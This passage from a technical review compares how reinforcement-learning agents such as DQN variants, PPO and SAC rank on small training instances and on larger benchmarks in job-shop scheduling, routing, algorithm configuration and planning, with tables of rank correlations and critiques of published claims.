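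The agents trained on 6×6 job-shop instances, ranked by optimality gap, give this calculation for Taillard:

| Agent | Rank on new 6×6 | Rank on Taillard | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9 | 1 | 8 | 64 |
| DQN | 8 | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| Double | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Prioritized | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Dueling | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Noisy | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Distributional | 3 | 9 | −6 | 36 |
| Multi-step | 7 | 8 | −1 | 1 |
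| Rainbow | 5 | 7 | −2 | 4 |

The squared differences sum to 120, so the correlation is exactly 0. The nine agents form 36 pairs, and in 18 of them the agent that did better on new 6×6 instances did worse on Taillard. Results on the new 6×6 instances therefore predicted which of two agents would do better on Taillard no better than chance.

Repeating this calculation for every training size and benchmark gives the following correlations. The first three benchmarks are for the job-shop problem. The last two are for the flexible problem, and their correlations use the in-distribution ranking on flexible instances. Tied agents share the average of their ranks.

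| Trained on | Taillard | Demirkol | Lawrence | Brandimarte | Dauzère |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6×6 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.07 | −0.22 | 0.52 |
| 10×5 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| 20×10 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

On the job-shop problem, the in-distribution ranking of the agents trained on small instances barely predicts their ranking on the benchmarks. The ranking of the agents trained on 20×10 instances is a much better predictor, and only 5 of the 36 pairs of agents swap order on Taillard. The pattern is the same but weaker on the flexible problem.

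The in-distribution winner can still be a good choice when the correlation across all nine agents is poor. On average over the nine job-shop comparisons, the winner's gap is 1.1 percentage points above the lowest on the benchmark, compared with 3.9 points for an agent picked at random. On the flexible problem, the figures are 2.0 and 3.1. Double DQN, the winner at 6×6, is only half a point behind PPO on Taillard, even though the correlation there is 0.

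### What nine agents can establish

If two rankings of nine agents were unrelated, their correlation would be at least 0.70 in either direction about one time in twenty. Of the fifteen correlations, only the 0.87 for Taillard is that large. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.66 to 0.66 for a correlation of 0, and about 0.48 to 0.97 for a correlation of 0.87. These intervals are wide, but they still understate the uncertainty because they assume nine independent cases, and eight of the nine agents are versions of DQN.

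The zero correlation with Taillard also depends on two agents. PPO and distributional DQN contribute 100 of the 120 in the sum of squared rank differences, because one rose eight places and the other fell six. The correlation is 0.43 without PPO and 0.71 without both, so the other seven agents kept roughly the same order. The 20×10 result depends less on PPO, since the correlation with Taillard there is still 0.81 without it.

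Chance differences in rank between agents that perform almost equally also pull the correlation towards zero. On new 6×6 instances, noisy, multi-step and plain DQN had average makespans of 555.00, 555.07 and 555.13, yet they have three different ranks. All eight value-based agents are within 1.2 percentage points of each other at that size, compared with 3.6 at 20×10. Part of the contrast between the training sizes may therefore come from how clearly each test separates the agents rather than from how well they transfer.

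### What changes in each benchmark

The correlations would be easier to interpret if each benchmark changed only one thing. Taillard's benchmark comes closest, because its processing times and machine orders follow the same rules as the training generator. To set each job's machine order, Taillard started with the machines in numerical order and, at each position in turn, swapped the machine there with one chosen at random from that position onwards, which makes every order equally likely.

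The published instances stand apart in size and also because Taillard selected them for difficulty. He preferred instances where the best schedule remained far above a lower bound and repeated searches produced different schedules, a choice he called "very subjective".

Size has two parts: the number of operations and the number of jobs per machine. Taillard's instances have between 225 and 2,000 operations, which is 6 to 56 times as many as a 6×6 instance but only 1.1 to 10 times as many as a 20×10 instance. The 6×6 training instances also have as many jobs as machines, while six of Taillard's eight sizes have more jobs than machines. The ratio of jobs to machines changes the kind of difficulty. Taillard's search reached the lower bound on none of the 15×15 instances he generated but on 97% of the 100×20 ones, which have five jobs per machine.

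The tests at 30×10 and 40×10 make it less clear that a smaller jump in size explains why the ranking at 20×10 carries over better. Their instances come from the training generator without any selection. For job-shop agents trained on 20×10, the correlation with the in-distribution ranking is 0.90 at 30×10 and 0.33 at 40×10 (0.67 and 0.45 on the flexible problem). The ranking therefore predicted the job-shop order at 40×10 less well than the order on Taillard, even though most Taillard instances are larger. The job-shop agents are closer together at 40×10, with a spread of 2.8 points against 5.1 on Taillard, so small differences can move an agent several places. Noisy DQN's fall from third to last accounts for almost half of the sum of squared rank differences at 40×10.

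The Demirkol instances differ from the training instances in routing, the order in which jobs visit the machines, as well as in the range of processing times. Demirkol, Mehta and Uzsoy (1998) published 600 random flow-shop and job-shop problems with three types of routing in *Benchmarks for shop scheduling problems*. In a flow shop, every job visits the machines in the same order. Half of the 80 job-shop instances now used with the makespan objective have random routing. In the other half, every job must finish its work on one set of machines before it moves to a second set, so queues build up at different machines at different times. The training generator is extremely unlikely to produce such a two-set instance.

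Lawrence's instances are usually described as having processing times from 5 to 99 and a random machine order for each job, which is almost the training distribution. Several of their sizes, such as 10×5 and 20×10, are also training sizes, so many of these agents face a mixture of familiar and moderately larger problems. Even so, the in-distribution ranking at 10×5 has a correlation of only 0.29 with the ranking on Lawrence.

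For the flexible problem, the Dauzère instances are much larger in scale than the training instances. Their best known schedules have an average makespan of 2,213, while the reference schedules for the three training sizes average between 73 and 207. Distributional DQN did not fail on Dauzère, although its range of returns was set by hand for the training sizes. It came sixth or seventh of the nine, with a gap of about 12 to 13%.

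The ranking of agents on Taillard correlates with their ranking on Demirkol at 0.90 for agents trained on 6×6, 0.92 for 10×5 and 0.83 for 20×10. An agent's place on one set of large instances predicts its place on another very well, even though the processing times and routing differ. The Taillard ranking correlates less with the ranking on Lawrence, whose instances are smaller, at 0.28, 0.74 and 0.63 for the same three training sizes.

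This agreement suggests that size affects the ranking more than the other changes do. It also rules out noise from a small number of test instances as the main explanation for the low correlations at 6×6 and 10×5. If the benchmark results were mostly noise, two separate benchmarks wouldn't rank the same networks so similarly. The trained networks differ in how well they handle large instances, and the small in-distribution tests did not reveal this difference. The agreement doesn't show whether the difference comes from the learning method or the particular training run.

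### The published summary against the tables

The tables hardly bear out plain DQN's reported lead on Brandimarte, which Corrêa and colleagues took as a sign that some extensions overfit:

| DQN's rank on Brandimarte | By average gap | By average makespan |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 6×6 | 7th | 9th |
| Trained on 10×5 | 2nd | 2nd |
| Trained on 20×10 | 3rd | 1st |

Plain DQN leads in one of the six rankings. The two measures give different results because an average makespan gives more weight to long schedules. Ten wasted units add 20% to a 50-unit schedule and 2% to a 500-unit one, but they add the same amount to the average makespan in both cases.

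The reported advantage of double and prioritized DQN over plain DQN on the job-shop benchmarks is better supported. It holds in 16 of 18 comparisons, and both exceptions involve agents trained on 6×6 and tested on Lawrence.

Corrêa and colleagues described the other extensions as generally better than double and prioritized DQN on familiar instances and worse on the benchmarks. It is doubtful that they were better on familiar instances. Double DQN was the best of all nine agents in distribution at 6×6 and 20×5. At the three training sizes whose agents were also tested on the benchmarks, the other four single extensions and Rainbow beat double or prioritized DQN in 14 of 30 in-distribution comparisons (47%). On the job-shop benchmarks, they did so in 28 of 90 (31%). That drop is in the direction Corrêa and colleagues describe, but it starts from rough equality. Double DQN's good results in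 distribution mostly came with good results on the benchmarks, which is no evidence that any agent overfit.

A larger change concerns PPO. This table counts how often a value-based agent had a lower gap than the PPO agent trained on the same size:

| Test | Job-shop | Flexible job-shop |
|---|---|---|
| New instances at 6×6, 10×5 and 20×10 | 15 of 24 | 17 of 24 |
| 30×10 and 40×10, trained on 20×10 | 0 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
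| Public benchmarks | 9 of 72 | 9 of 48 |

On the flexible problem, the value-based agents went from winning 71% of their comparisons with PPO to winning 19% on the benchmarks, though Corrêa and colleagues described their advantage there as "slightly reduced". A few value-based agents competed for the top places on each flexible benchmark, but the typical one lost to PPO.

### The December 2025 revision

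Corrêa and colleagues revised their paper in December 2025. In the new abstract, they say that value-based agents have lower variance, converge more stably, and generalise better across sizes and distributions than policy-gradient agents. They also suggest that the relative performance of the two families may depend on problem flexibility and instance size.

The May results support the claim about generalisation only for larger flexible instances from the training generator, where value-based agents won 13 of 16 comparisons with PPO. Those agents lost all 16 comparisons on the job-shop problem and won 18 of 120 across the public benchmarks. The claim about convergence also differs from the May account, in which PPO converged faster and more steadily than most value-based agents at 15×10 and 20×10.

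The abstract contains no figures and doesn't mention a change to the experiments, so the reason for the new conclusion is unclear. New training runs, different PPO settings or another way of averaging the results could each have reversed the earlier one. If new training runs alone were enough, the ranking from May was fragile. Until the change is explained, the two versions together are weak evidence that either family transfers better in general.

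An overall average would be a poor way to tell whether the in-distribution ranking predicts the shifted one. The averages over random instances in the May tables combine five in-distribution tests with two at larger sizes, so an agent can lead overall without being good at both. *Curriculum Learning with GNN-based Reinforcement Learning for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) compares training on one size with training on gradually larger instances, keeping the model, evaluation and hardware the same. It scores unseen sizes and the final target size separately, which reveals trade-offs that a single average would hide.

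### One training run per agent

All of these comparisons seem to use one training run per agent and size. Testing each network on 100 new instances measures that network's quality fairly well, but it doesn't show how good the network would have been if training had started from different random weights, seen different instances or explored differently. The agreement between the Taillard and Demirkol results doesn't show this either, because the same trained networks were tested on both benchmarks.

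In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained several agents 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew a handful of those runs as if each handful were a separate study. The median scores varied so much between handfuls that comparisons based on a few runs could mislead researchers about which agent was better. They recommended replacing single scores with intervals calculated by resampling the training runs. They also recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It uses more of the data than a median does and is less sensitive to a few extreme runs than an ordinary average.

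Applying any of this to the scheduling results would require more training. *Reducing the Computational Cost of Deep Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2021) describes five independent runs as the usual minimum for meaningful confidence bounds. Corrêa and colleagues trained nine agents on five sizes of two problems, or 90 networks in total, so five runs of each would mean 450 training runs.

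Repeated runs matter most for distributional DQN and PPO, the two agents behind the zero correlation. Distributional DQN came last on Taillard, although its versions trained on other sizes did well there, and repeated runs would show whether a single bad run caused this. Luck is a less convincing explanation for PPO's rise, because its first places on Taillard came from three separately trained networks.

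### Tuning and the choice of network

PPO may have ranked last at 6×6 in distribution partly because nobody had tuned its settings for job-shop instances. If tuning it for small instances had raised it to first place there, its success on Taillard would not count as a reversal, and the observed change in rank would be the result of an unfair in-distribution test. Tuning is a less plausible explanation for PPO's lead on the benchmarks, since PPO was adjusted the least, though its extra training schedules may have helped.

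The method for choosing which version of a network to keep also favours in-distribution results. Corrêa and colleagues validated each agent every ten epochs on instances of the training size, and kept the best of about 300 versions for the smaller sizes and 500 for the larger ones. An agent whose performance swings between checks is more likely to get an unusually good score on one of them, so the version kept may be one that happens to suit instances of the training size.

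The procedure for choosing which version of each network to keep could change the shifted ranking even if the agents can learn the same things. A second validation set of larger instances, separate from the benchmarks, would show how often the procedure discards a version that handles larger instances better. If choosing versions with this set shrank the losses on Taillard, part of the apparent overfitting would have come from the selection procedure.

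### A contrast from image classification

Researchers have usually found higher correlations in image classification than the low ones at 6×6 and 10×5. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) compared the accuracy of hundreds of image classifiers on familiar and shifted test sets. The classifiers differed in architecture, training time and amount of training data. The shifts included newly collected versions of standard test sets, satellite images from later years, and wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations.

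Accuracy usually fell on the shifted images, but the classifiers' ranking changed little. Miller and colleagues plotted accuracy on the shifted images against in-distribution accuracy, rescaling both axes with the probit function to spread out differences near 0% and 100%, and the points lay close to a straight line. In the terms used for schedulers, this is a generalisation gap with few rank reversals. However, the relationship was much weaker for tissue images from a new hospital and for some kinds of artificial image corruption.

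The contrast with scheduling is smaller than it looks. The classifiers ranged from poor to excellent, which makes a correlation easy to detect. Eight of the nine schedulers trained on 6×6 were within 1.2 percentage points of each other in distribution. Nine classifiers with almost identical accuracy could also change rank on a shifted test, even if they all lay near the same line. At 20×10, the schedulers' range was wider and their correlations were higher.

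A closer comparison would need many more schedulers of varying quality. The versions that Corrêa and colleagues validated during training could supply them, from early networks that schedule badly to the final ones. Each version would get one score on new 6×6 instances and another on Taillard. If the scores of the PPO and value-based versions fell along one line, improvement on 6×6 instances would carry over to Taillard in the same way for both families. If the PPO versions had lower gaps on Taillard than value-based versions with the same 6×6 score, and repeated training gave the same result, the learning method would be affecting transfer.

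## Comparisons on routing, planning and other problems of variable size

If acting on predicted values makes an agent transfer badly to larger instances, the weakness should appear outside scheduling too. Routing is a close parallel because a single network can handle any number of stops.

### Travelling-salesman tours and orienteering

In the travelling-salesman problem, the agent gets a set of points, called nodes, and looks for the shortest tour that visits each one once and returns to the start. Schröder, Kastius and Schlosser (2026), in *A comparison of state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, placed random nodes in a unit square and compared five agents. DQN, in its double version, was the only one that chose actions by their predicted values when tested. PPO and three others used a policy network:

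- Plain policy gradient (PG) adjusts the probability of each action by the total reward that followed it, without a critic.
- Advantage actor-critic (A2C) adds a critic but lacks PPO's limit on policy changes.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) learns action values, as DQN does, and uses them to train a separate policy network. It also earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, which encourages exploration.

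All five used a transformer that Kool, van Hoof and Welling had designed for routing. Its encoder updates each node's representation from all the others, using learned attention weights, and ignores the order the nodes are listed in. To choose the next stop, a decoder combines the average of all the node representations with those of the tour's first and latest stops, then scores every unvisited node.

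Schröder and colleagues tuned every agent on 20-node tours. For each agent, they compared learning rates, schedules and method-specific settings, such as the number of real rewards in DQN's targets, as described in their paper's supplement. This is fairer than the scheduling comparison, where only the value-based agents had settings chosen for the job-shop problem. However, every agent's settings were chosen to suit 20 nodes and may not have suited larger tours.

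After training on 20 nodes, DQN, A2C and PPO had best average tour lengths of 3.93 to 3.94, compared with 3.87 for SAC and 4.08 for PG. The shortest possible tours average 3.84, and random tours average 10.43.

Schröder and colleagues then trained each agent again on problems of which half had 15 nodes and half had 25, so the average was still 20. They label these agents "15,25". The table gives average tour lengths on 1,000 instances of each size, with ranks in brackets.

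| Agent | Trained on | 20 nodes | 50 nodes | 100 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 20 | 3.898 (1) | 6.149 (2) | 9.282 (2) |
| SAC | 15,25 | 3.905 (2) | 6.080 (1) | 9.018 (1) |
| DQN | 20 | 3.928 (5) | 6.557 (8) | 10.514 (10) |
| DQN | 15,25 | 3.919 (3) | 6.353 (5) | 9.832 (6) |
| A2C | 20 | 3.945 (7) | 6.449 (7) | 9.972 (7) |
| A2C | 15,25 | 3.923 (4) | 6.290 (3) | 9.543 (3) |
| PPO | 20 | 3.928 (6) | 6.373 (6) | 9.759 (5) |
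| PPO | 15,25 | 3.953 (8) | 6.293 (4) | 9.551 (4) |
| PG | 20 | 4.066 (9) | 6.712 (9) | 10.393 (8) |
| PG | 15,25 | 4.107 (10) | 6.767 (10) | 10.408 (9) |

DQN and PPO agents trained on 20 nodes performed equally well at that size. At 100 nodes, DQN's tours were 7.7% longer than PPO's. They were also longer than those of plain policy gradient, which had been 3.5% worse than DQN at 20 nodes. The DQN agent trained on two sizes fell too, from third place to fifth and then sixth.

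The ranking of the two SAC agents also reversed. The agent trained on 20 nodes beat the agent trained on mixed sizes by 0.2% at 20 nodes but lost to it by 2.9% at 100. Both used the same algorithm, so a difference in training sizes alone can cause a reversal. SAC was already ahead of the other algorithms at 20 nodes, so its lead over them was not a reversal.

In the orienteering problem, the agent chooses which nodes to visit and in what order, collects a prize at each, and must return to its starting point within a length limit. Schröder and colleagues kept the settings they had tuned for the travelling-salesman problem. On 20 nodes, DQN had the highest average prize total, about 5.10, followed by SAC at 5.02, A2C and PPO at 4.85, and PG at 4.55. The best possible average is 5.39. On larger instances, DQN fell behind even more than it had on the travelling-salesman problem, and SAC was the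 best agent at 100 nodes.

Schröder and colleagues report one score per agent and size, without the variation across repeated training runs. A single unlucky run probably does not explain DQN's decline, though, because the decline occurred on both problems and with both mixtures of training sizes.

### Why DQN fell behind on larger tours

Schröder and colleagues argue that value-based agents transfer poorly to problems of a different size because action values depend on size. An agent that has learned to predict the remaining tour length on 20-node problems is unlikely to predict it correctly on 100-node problems. A policy network doesn't need exact values and can learn a general strategy for choosing the next node. SAC also learns values, but uses them only to train its policy network.

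This explanation is incomplete, because predictions that are all wrong by the same amount do not change the choice of action. From 20 to 100 nodes, the average length of the shortest tour roughly doubles, from 3.84 to 7.76, while the average leg shrinks from 0.19 to 0.08. DQN therefore has to detect smaller differences between actions from predictions of larger totals, so an error that was harmless at 20 nodes could change its choice at 100.

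DQN was similarly fragile in training. After about 12 million samples, its tours suddenly became much longer, and it needed about a million more samples to recover. Schröder and colleagues suggest that tiny changes in the predicted values can lead to very different tours.

Mixed-size training gives their explanation some support. At 100 nodes, it shortened DQN's tours by 6.5%, A2C's by 4.3%, SAC's by 2.8% and PPO's by 2.1%. An agent whose predictions depend on problem size should gain most from training on several sizes. DQN also had the most room to improve, but PG had performed almost as badly and gained nothing.

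SAC's success shows that an agent can learn values by bootstrapping and still transfer well. The harm may come from using the values to choose actions at test time. But SAC differs from DQN in other ways, and Schröder and colleagues think it transferred well because its bonus for randomness made it more robust. They didn't test this by varying the bonus and measuring the effect at 100 nodes. In their tuning runs on 20 nodes, small fixed bonuses worked best, and the version that adjusted the bonus automatically also reduced it quickly.

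A different reward can stop the returns from growing with the instance. *iScheduler* (2026) describes a DQN agent that decides the order in which to schedule the processes of a cloud-computing platform, where the aim is to keep the cost of the required resources low. The agent gets one reward at the end, proportional to a lower bound on the cost divided by the cost it achieved, so the reward stays in the same range at any size. (The values of early decisions still depend on size, because a discount factor of 0.9 shrinks the final reward at every step.)

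The agent trained on instances with 100 processes. On instances with 300, the full system's average cost was 5,470, compared with 7,560 for the best of four competing optimisation methods. This shows that a system built around a value-based agent can remain useful at three times the training size. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because an exact solver schedules each process after the agent picks it.

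### Changing only the size of the training instances

The two SAC agents differed only in the sizes they trained on. *Scalable Production Scheduling* (Hoss, Link and Klarmann, 2026) made the same kind of comparison with PPO on the job-shop problem, over a much wider range of sizes. It trained separate agents on different numbers of jobs and machines and tested them on 1,820 instances from 5×5 to 100×20. The random instances followed the same rules as those of Corrêa and colleagues. The agent trained on 20×20 instances had the lowest average optimality gap over all tested shapes, ahead of agents trained on smaller and larger instances.

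Hoss and colleagues explain this by the ratio of jobs to machines:

- **Far fewer jobs than machines:** jobs rarely compete for a machine, so simple rules work and the agent learns little about resolving conflicts.
- **About as many jobs as machines:** competition is intense and bad decisions are costly, so the agent has to learn how to resolve conflicts.
- **Far more jobs than machines:** there is nearly always work waiting for each machine, which makes a near-optimal schedule easier to find. An agent trained only here may overfit to these conditions.

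Their structural saturation hypothesis is that congestion becomes fully developed at a certain training size, which they place at 20×20. A policy trained at that size would have learned to resolve conflicts in a way that works at any scale, so it could treat a 100×20 instance as a chain of smaller congested problems.

The ratio of jobs to machines can't be the whole explanation. Instances of 6×6 and 10×10 also have one job per machine, yet 20×20 was the best training size, so the number of operations must matter too. The results of Corrêa and colleagues are also hard to explain mainly by the ratio. On Taillard's benchmark, their PPO agent trained on 20×10 (ratio 2) did slightly better than the one trained on 6×6 (ratio 1).

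The amount of training data may have contributed too. Hoss and colleagues used four schedules' worth of decisions in each update, which is 144 decisions at 6×6 and 1,600 at 20×20. Comparing agents trained on 20×20 and 40×10 would be a cleaner test of the ratio, because both sizes have 400 operations.

The 20×20 agent was the best generalist, but agents chosen for each size still beat it. Hoss and colleagues compared it with a composite that uses the best size-specific agent for each shape, and with a hand-written rule that combines due dates with the amount of work remaining. These are some of the average makespans:

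| Instances | Size-specific agents | 20×20 agent | Excess over size-specific | Hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 6×6 | 533.5 | 585.1 | 9.7% | 591.5 |
| Random 10×10 | 949.2 | 1,008.0 | 6.2% | 1,031.3 |
| Random 20×20 | 1,987.8 | 2,079.7 | 4.6% | 2,093.3 |
| Taillard 20×15 | 1,755.4 | 1,845.2 | 5.1% | 1,836.7 |
| Taillard 20×20 | 2,053.8 | 2,156.5 | 5.0% | 2,164.7 |
| Taillard 30×20 | 2,594.2 | 2,756.0 | 6.2% | 2,726.4 |
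| Taillard 100×20 | 6,263.4 | 6,423.0 | 2.5% | 6,837.4 |

The size-specific agents won all 13 comparisons of this kind. On Taillard's 20×15 and 30×20 instances, the generalist lost even to the hand-written rule, although Hoss and colleagues write that it outperforms such rules.

The generalist trained on 20×20 instances, so it should do about as well at that size as a specialist, yet it was 4.6% worse on random instances and 5.0% worse on Taillard's. Choosing the best of several trained agents for the composite could produce such a difference, but Hoss and colleagues don't explain it. Because a difference of about 5% arose without any change of size, the 2.5% difference at 100×20 can't be read as the loss from transfer.

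These differences between agents trained with the same algorithm are about as large as many of the differences between algorithms in the scheduling comparison. A ranking of algorithms trained at only one size may therefore depend as much on that size as on the algorithms.

### Failing to train and failing to transfer

An agent can do badly on large instances even when it has trained on them, because it may fail to learn from them. When Hoss and colleagues gave a single reward at the end of each schedule, training on 20×20 and larger instances did not converge reliably. They had to add a reward after each step for keeping the jobs at an even pace.

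Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, studied this kind of failure without any transfer. They trained double DQN and PPO to control a genetic algorithm, a search method that makes random changes to candidate solutions and keeps the good ones. The task, called OneMax, is to find a hidden string of n bits given only the number of correct bits in each guess. In each round, the algorithm makes λ altered copies of its current string and picks the best copy. It then makes λ mixtures of that copy and the current string, and replaces the current string with the best result if that result is at least as good.

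The agent sees the number of correct bits, f, and chooses λ from the powers of two up to n. Theorists had already derived a good policy,

$$\lambda = \sqrt{\frac{n}{n-f}}.$$

For a string of 100 bits, λ should be 2 when 75 bits are correct and 10 when 99 are. Making more copies is worth the extra computation near the end, when improvements are rare.

Nguyen and colleagues trained each agent ten times at each of four sizes and tested it at the size it had trained on. Double DQN's average gap to the theoretical policy, rounded to the available values of λ, was 3.23% at size 50 and grew with size. PPO failed to learn the task reliably even at 50. The best policies from all the runs give a slightly milder picture. This table shows how much longer the genetic algorithm ran with them than with the rounded theoretical policy, where a negative figure means it was faster:

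| Agent | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double DQN, γ = 0.99 | −0.9% | 8.5% | 12.8% | 36.8% |
| Double DQN, γ = 1 | −10.0% | −7.3% | −6.1% | −4.3% |
| Double DQN, γ = 0.99, shifted reward | −10.2% | −8.3% | −8.3% | −4.9% |
| PPO, γ = 0.99 | 1.0% | 12.4% | 25.0% | 35.5% |
| PPO, γ = 1 | 1.4% | 11.9% | 22.5% | 34.8% |

The best PPO policy at size 50 was about 1% slower than the theoretical policy. Good and bad policies differ little at that size, so the failure is clearer on the larger problems.

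The agents tended to get stuck on λ = 1. Their reward was the number of newly correct bits minus the number of strings evaluated. A large λ uses about 2λ evaluations immediately, while some of its benefit comes later. With γ = 0.99, rewards much more than 100 steps away count for little. A run under the rounded theoretical policy lasts about 67 steps at size 50 and 150 at size 100, so runs on the larger problem extend beyond those 100 steps. Setting γ to 1 let double DQN beat the theoretical policy at all four sizes.

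Double DQN also improved when Nguyen and colleagues subtracted a constant from every reward. This doesn't change the best policy if runs have a fixed length, but it lowers the true values of all actions below the network's initial predictions. When the agent tries an action, its estimate for that action then falls below those for untried actions, which pushes it to explore. Nguyen and colleagues set the constant automatically from the rewards seen at the start of training. With this change, double DQN learned well even at size 2,000, where its best policy was 2.3% faster than the theoretical one, while the policy from undiscounted training without the shift was 5.5% slower.

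PPO was much harder to fix. With the original reward, removing the discount barely helped. Removing the discount and dividing the reward by n produced a good policy at size 50, but not at the larger sizes. A bonus for randomness kept PPO exploring but didn't lead to a stable policy, and four times as much training didn't help either. An automatic search over PPO's settings made training steadier but found no better policies for the larger problems. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to variance. Without discounting, the total reward varies far more between long runs, and PPO's updates depend directly on those totals.

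PPO's performance can also decline during training on large routing problems. *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports results for a version of PPO that treats a whole solution as one action. On 100-node travelling-salesman problems, this version performed best after 9 to 18 epochs and then got worse. On problems where vehicles have limited capacity, it performed best after 5 to 24 epochs.

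The genetic-algorithm results reverse those from routing, where DQN did badly on large instances, so policy-gradient agents have no general advantage at large sizes. DQN had learned 20-node tours well but failed to transfer that skill to larger ones, while PPO failed to learn the larger problems in the genetic-algorithm study at all.

Corrêa and colleagues' job-shop results include both kinds of failure. The value-based agents trained on 6×6 instances lost their lead over PPO on Taillard's benchmark, which is a failure to transfer. Those trained on 20×10 instances were already behind PPO on instances from the training distribution, so their weakness began in training. Double DQN recovered at γ = 1, which makes it more plausible that their discount factor of 0.99 hurt their performance.

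Training a second agent on large instances helps to tell the two failures apart. If it does well on them, the method can learn good policies at that size, and the agent trained on small instances failed to transfer. Distributional DQN is an example, since only its 6×6 version did badly on Taillard. If the second agent also does badly, its training is the first thing to examine.

A learned policy can also transfer to other problem sizes as a formula. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, extended the study to four settings of the genetic algorithm. PPO's policies often collapsed during training, while double DQN's did not. The researchers then turned double DQN's behaviour into short formulas, such as setting one of the population sizes to twice the theoretical value.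 Such a formula applies at any n without running the network again. After automatic tuning, the formulas beat the existing policies over a wide range of problem sizes.

### When a general policy cannot be optimal

An agent may also transfer badly because the best solutions to small problems don't follow any simple rule that extends to large ones. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2025) examines this possibility in classical planning. A planning domain defines the types of facts and actions, and an instance supplies the objects, the starting state and the goal. The agents trained on small instances of ten domains and then had to solve larger instances. They learned through actor-critic policy-gradient methods and used a graph network to score each possible next state.

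Blocksworld is a domain where a general policy is easy to write but an optimal one is not. The agent moves one block at a time, either onto the table or onto another block, and a block can move only if nothing is on top of it. A block is in place if it and everything below it already match the goal. Two rules solve every instance:

1. If a block can move straight to its final place, move it there.
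2. Otherwise, move any clear block that is out of place to the table.

This policy never moves a block more than twice, but the word "any" can make it suboptimal. Suppose one tower has A on B, and another has C on E on D. The goal is to have A on D in one tower and E on C on B in the other. A can't move to D because C and E are in the way, and C can't move to B because A is in the way. The second rule therefore allows either A or C to go to the table.

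| Move | A goes first | C goes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to the table | C to the table |
| 2 | C onto B | E to the table |
| 3 | E onto C | A onto D |
| 4 | A onto D | C onto B |
| 5 | | E onto C |

Moving A first takes four moves and moving C first takes five. Checking both options is easy with five blocks. With many blocks, the blockages overlap and finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for all instances unless P = NP. A network that makes each decision with limited computation can solve every Blocksworld instance, but it can't be expected to find the shortest plan every time.

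Training usually rewards the shortest plan, so on small instances the agent can learn optimal choices that no compact rule extends to larger instances. Ståhlberg and colleagues call this the trade-off between optimality and generality.

The trade-off was harmless in their Blocksworld tests. The agents trained on 4 to 7 blocks and solved every test instance, with up to 17 blocks when the goal was one tower and up to 20 when it was several. On the 16 single-tower instances for which a planner found optimal solutions, the standard agent's plans totaled 478 steps, compared with 476 for the optimal plans. Ståhlberg and colleagues found this surprising. A learned rule can be almost optimal at the sizes tested even though a rule that is optimal for every instance may be impossible.

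Ståhlberg and colleagues also compared acting on a policy with acting on values in Blocksworld, using the critic instead of the policy to choose the next state. With one of their two training methods, the critic failed on three eight-block problems, where its best move differed from the policy's. Eight blocks was the smallest test size, so these failures don't look like a problem with scale. This comparison is closer than DQN against PPO because the policy and the critic were trained together and shared most of their network. But it covers only one domain, and the critic had learned the values of the current policy, whereas DQN is trained to estimate optimal values.

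Agents did much worse in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages within and between cities. Optimal planning is NP-hard there too. The graph network also had a more basic limitation, since it couldn't work out whether a vehicle carrying a package was in the package's destination city. That requires relating three objects at once, which is beyond this type of network. Ståhlberg and colleagues corrected the two problems one after the other:

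| Logistics agent | Test instances solved | Plan length relative to optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 of 22 | 63.8 times |
| With an added fact about the package's city | 20 of 22 | 4.53 times |
| With the added fact and a new objective | 22 of 22 | 1.11 times |

(The last column covers only instances that both the agent and the optimal planner solved, so the rows don't compare exactly the same instances.)

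The new objective rewarded the agent for reaching the goal without looping, instead of for minimising the number of steps. The added fact accounted for 12 of the 14 newly solved instances. The new objective mainly made the plans shorter, even though it no longer rewarded short plans. The Logistics results therefore support both explanations, but the network's limitation was the larger obstacle to solving the test instances.

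Agents failed in two other domains for different reasons. In one, the agent collects rewards on a grid, and the nearest reward could be too far away for a network with 30 rounds of updates to measure the distance. In Spanner, the agent must pick up enough spanners before it walks down a corridor to tighten nuts. The agent failed when there were more spanners or nuts than in training. A version that computed exact values for its policy over all training states solved every test instance, which suggests the original agents had seen too few dead ends.

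These failures would all look like distribution overfitting in a table of test scores, but they need different remedies. Training on more varied small instances might help an agent that relies on quirks of its training generator, but it wouldn't let a graph network relate three objects at once or make a rule that is optimal for small instances extend to large ones.

The trade-off could affect value-based agents more than policy-gradient agents. Ståhlberg and colleagues note that a policy is often easier to express than a value function. In Blocksworld, two rules are enough to reach the goal, while calculating the exact number of remaining moves is as hard as finding the shortest plan. DQN trains towards exact optimal values, which no compact network can represent at every problem size. The critic's good results in Blocksworld are a reason to be cautious about this argument, since approximate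 values were usually enough to choose a good move.

Job-shop scheduling is also NP-hard, and its agents learn to minimize makespan at their training size, so the trade-off might explain part of their losses on larger instances. Giving full reward for any schedule within, say, 10% of the reference solution would test this. If agents trained this way did slightly worse on new 6×6 instances but better on Taillard's larger ones, training for optimal small schedules would be one cause of those losses.

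## Comparisons in video games with new levels and altered rules

Video game tests change the levels or the rules but keep the screen and the set of controls the same size, whereas most of the routing and planning tests keep the rules and change the size of the problem.

### New levels from the same generator

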